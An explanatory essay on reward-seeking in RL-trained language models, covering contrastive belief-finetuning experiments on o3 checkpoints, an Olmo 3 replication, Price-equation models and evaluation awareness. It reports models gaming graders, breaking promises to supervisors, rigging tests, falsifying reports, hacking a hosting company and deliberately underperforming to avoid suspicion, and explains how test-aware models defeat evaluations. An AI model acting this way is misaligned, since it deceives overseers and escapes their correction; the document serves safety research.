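The premise about representation is false for CoinRun, where the agent sees a picture of the level and the reward only adjusts the network's weights afterwards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model can consistently take highly rewarded actions without any concept of reward. Meinke notes that, in the extreme case, it could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. But a language model has read a great deal about tests, graders and reinforcement learning, so it has the concepts it needs to represent reward.

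Some models change their answers based on how they expect to be judged. In one test, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to answers it was not authorised to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

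### Reward-seeking is not reward-hacking

*Reward-hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking with four cases.

| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaves as intended** | Could rig the tests of its code, expects a grader to notice, and refrains | Solves the coding task |
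| **Behaves in an unintended way** | Concludes that rigging the tests will earn more, and rigs them | A boat in a video game spins in circles because this earns points |

The model in the top left cell is the difficult one for designers because it earns full marks in training and its actions don't reveal why. Meinke expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have derived it from pursuing a high reward. But a cruder habit of completing tasks by any available means could perhaps produce the same behaviour, so the incident alone doesn't establish their motive.

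In reply to a reader of *Physics of RL*, Meinke wrote that a reward-seeking model might behave perfectly well in new situations if it based its behavior on what a good grader would reward there.

### Changing beliefs instead of tasks

As long as the intended objective and the predicted reward favor the same behavior, new tasks can't show which one a model pursues, but an experimenter can change what the model predicts will be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and set both the same task. If the model pursues the intended objective, both copies should behave the same way.

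Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly because the false beliefs are often implausible and a capable model may take the statement for a test. One model in the study said it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues a model's training on invented papers, news articles and textbook passages that treat the false claim as fact.

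A single belief would not be enough. Suppose the documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to the fore. In each copy, the documents therefore set the grader against another authority: users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, defines the *grader gap* as

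(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other authority prefers loops) − (rate when the preferences are reversed).

If the two influences add up, the gap is the grader's influence minus the other authority's. For example, if the grader's preference moves the rate by 50 points and the user's by 20, the gap is 30. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both or weights them equally.

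The researchers applied this method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They measured three features of coding style across 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead set users, leadership and the regulation against one another, the gaps stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

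A higher-stakes experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
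|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the 87 per cent in the table before it was given any documents, so the documents about completion barely changed its behaviour. The documents about honesty nearly stopped it breaking promises. In the early checkpoint, both sets made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because all the documents discuss honesty. Comparing the two copies removes most of that effect. A second honesty evaluation, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

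To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every copy's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to flatter. They also tested two reward-hacking models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned hacking less thoroughly.

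These checks make the o3 result fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. However, the result concerns particular coding and honesty tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations but not others. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a company would add before release.

Designers can't easily use the experiment's method to remove reward-seeking. Suppose they use documents to teach a model that its grader rewards broken promises, and then reward it for keeping them. A reward-seeking model can correct its belief about the grader and keep its promises to get the reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of this problem in alignment training generally, and cite earlier work in which such training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

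The method may also stop working if developers start using it in training. A reader of the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether it works partly because no developer does this yet, so models have not learned to discount documents of this kind.

### An attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and not finding the effect. Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right, determines the reward.

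| | Højmark and colleagues | vigji |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's o3 | Olmo 3 |
| What the comparison covers | Several checkpoints within one reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from before and after RLVR |
| Result | The gap in favour of the grader grew | No such effect |
| Can outsiders rerun it? | Not on the o3 checkpoints | Yes, vigji published the code, documents and outputs |

The Olmo result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with automatic checks produces reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the finding on o3, because the models differ in too many ways, including their training tasks and what each had learned beforehand. Before RLVR, for instance, Olmo 3 learns from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. A gap near zero is also ambiguous by itself, since it could come from a model that weighs both authorities equally or from documents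 that failed to change the model's beliefs.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often Olmo 3 remarks that it is probably being evaluated. The rate was about 1 per cent in pretraining. It rose considerably when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during training on pairs of answers, and rose again during RLVR. The rate roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. A model can therefore become better at noticing tests without siding more with the grader. Running vigji's comparison at several points of a longer run could test whether much longer training would change that.

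### Why more variety might favour reward-seeking

A coding trick helps in a few environments, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. More varied training might therefore reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards more than it reinforces the trick.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the others 60 per cent. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success, the share of reward-seeking attempts rises to 0.08/0.62, or 12.9 per cent. Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. When a trait passes on unchanged, it reads

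change in the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait)/average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing by 0.62 gives the same increase of 2.9 points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies the equation to small language models during reinforcement learning. In a simulation simple enough for exact calculation, the equation followed the spread of a trait closely.

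If both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10 per cent. An accurate grader therefore neither promotes reward-seeking over an equally successful alternative nor removes it.

Meinke's *Physics of RL* extends this account to many environments. Each attempt either includes reasoning about the reward or relies on a "local skill" suited to that environment. Both kinds of attempt can improve until they always succeed, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. Progress in one environment also carries over partly to others. With a single environment, reward-seeking prevails if it starts with a higher success rate and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also prevail when both start with equal success rates, if its own skill improves fast enough.

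A simplified calculation shows what extra environments add. Let p be the share of attempts that seek reward and Δ their advantage in success rate. While p is small, a gradient step changes it at a rate of about C·Δ·p², where C measures how much progress elsewhere speeds it up. Reward-seeking then takes a time of about 1/(C·Δ·p) to become common. It has to do so before the local skills catch up, which we can say happens after a time τ. The condition is

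C > 1/(Δ·τ·p).

Suppose that Δ = 0.2, τ = 100, and each additional environment adds 10 per cent to the speed at which reward-seeking spreads but does not speed up the local skills.

| Initial share of reward-seeking | Environments needed for it to prevail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 1% | About 40 |
| 0.1% | About 490 |
| 0.01% | About 5,000 |

Meinke calls the required number the *critical diversity*. In his fuller model, too, a rarer starting tendency requires more environments, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. He also simulated environments that varied in their similarity to one another and in how well the model performed at the start. Diversity still favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills.

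*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several models and training pipelines. They argue that discussion of why traits spread has been mostly qualitative, and that measuring these pressures would let people test competing arguments.

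In Meinke's model, training runs until nothing changes, but developers have a fixed budget. Under a fixed budget, variety could still favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If all 10,000 attempts are in one environment, a trick that works only there gets up to 10,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick gets up to 100 chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets up to 10,000.

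### When the prediction fails

Variety also helps the intended objective if that objective works everywhere. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Similarly, "do what the user asked" earns full marks wherever the grader is accurate. Variety weakens local tricks such as going right, but when two strategies are both general, which one wins depends on how often the grader makes predictable mistakes, how common each strategy is at the start, and how easily each improves. Adding 1,000 tasks with careful graders may therefore be much safer than adding 1,000 equally varied tasks with careless graders.

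Reward-seeking also has to give the model some advantage. Another reader argued that if reasoning about the grader only adds overhead to skills the model needs anyway, training should improve those skills instead. The model also has to try reward-seeking often enough for training to reinforce it, as with switching tools in the puzzle study. And experience with one grader has to help the model predict the next. If every environment has its own grader with unrelated quirks, learning to exploit one may help little with the others.

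Meinke doesn't ask readers to take the details of his model seriously. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that improving at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that also thinks about its grader. He says the second assumption is probably unrealistic, and dropping it would make reward-seeking easier to reach. He proposes testing the model on language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage and the transfer between environments. The Olmo comparison doesn't test the model, because it varied the amount of training but not its diversity.

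### Models that recognise an evaluation

A model that behaves differently when it expects a grader creates a further problem for anyone who tests it. No record of its behaviour in tests can determine what it will do elsewhere, if four things are true:

- Every recorded situation is one that the model takes for an evaluation.
- Its behaviour can depend on that judgement.
- The observer sees only behaviour.
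- The observer can assume nothing about how behaviour in evaluations relates to behaviour outside them.

The proof starts with any system that fits the record, keeps its behaviour in recognised evaluations, and substitutes arbitrary behaviour everywhere else. The new system fits the record just as well, and more tests, or more varied ones, can't rule it out as long as the model recognises them all. This is the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, where the feature that never varies is that the model takes the situation for an evaluation. Like their lemma, the result doesn't show what training will produce.

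Weakening the first condition makes a large difference. Suppose the model mistakes a share u of tests for real use, and would misbehave in a share f of real situations like them. If n tests reveal no misbehaviour, the 3/p rule gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

f < 3/(n·u).

With 30,000 tests and u = 1 per cent, f is below 1 per cent, the same limit that 300 tests would give for a model that never recognised a test. At u = 0, the tests put no limit on f. More realistic tests raise u, but the observer still has to estimate it, and a model's remarks about being tested are an incomplete guide. In evaluations for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

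A model known to seek reward may do so for different reasons. It may value the grader's approval for itself, or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues do not separate these motives, because both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader. The two could lead to different behaviour when graders lose their power over the model, since a model that wants approval only as a means then has no reason to keep pleasing them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that their risks differ.

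### Evidence from inside the model and from its starting point

Reading a model's internal activity relaxes the condition that the observer sees only its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that detected awareness of a grader inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect what the model did. A model may notice the grader and ignore it, so awareness alone doesn't show reward-seeking. A stronger test would be to suppress the internal signal for "someone is grading this" and see whether the behaviour changes, but this works only if researchers have found the right signal.

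A model's state before reinforcement learning is also useful evidence. In the example with success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, one round of training adds 2.9 percentage points to a habit that starts at 10 per cent, but only 0.3 to one that starts at 1 per cent. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer" and studies how they depend on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. If two strategies earn the same reward, training creates no pressure to change their shares, so a model that starts out mostly doing what its designers intend may continue to do so.

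Designers can also reduce the number of cases in which the reward and the intended behaviour conflict, most obviously by fixing the grader. Designers can also use *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt openly permits an exploit, so that a model that uses it is following instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this helps only partly and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. They recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training, not only after deployment. In the o3 run, an early checkpoint's honesty depended only modestly on what it believed about the grader, and a developer who measured this dependence at intervals could have seen it grow.
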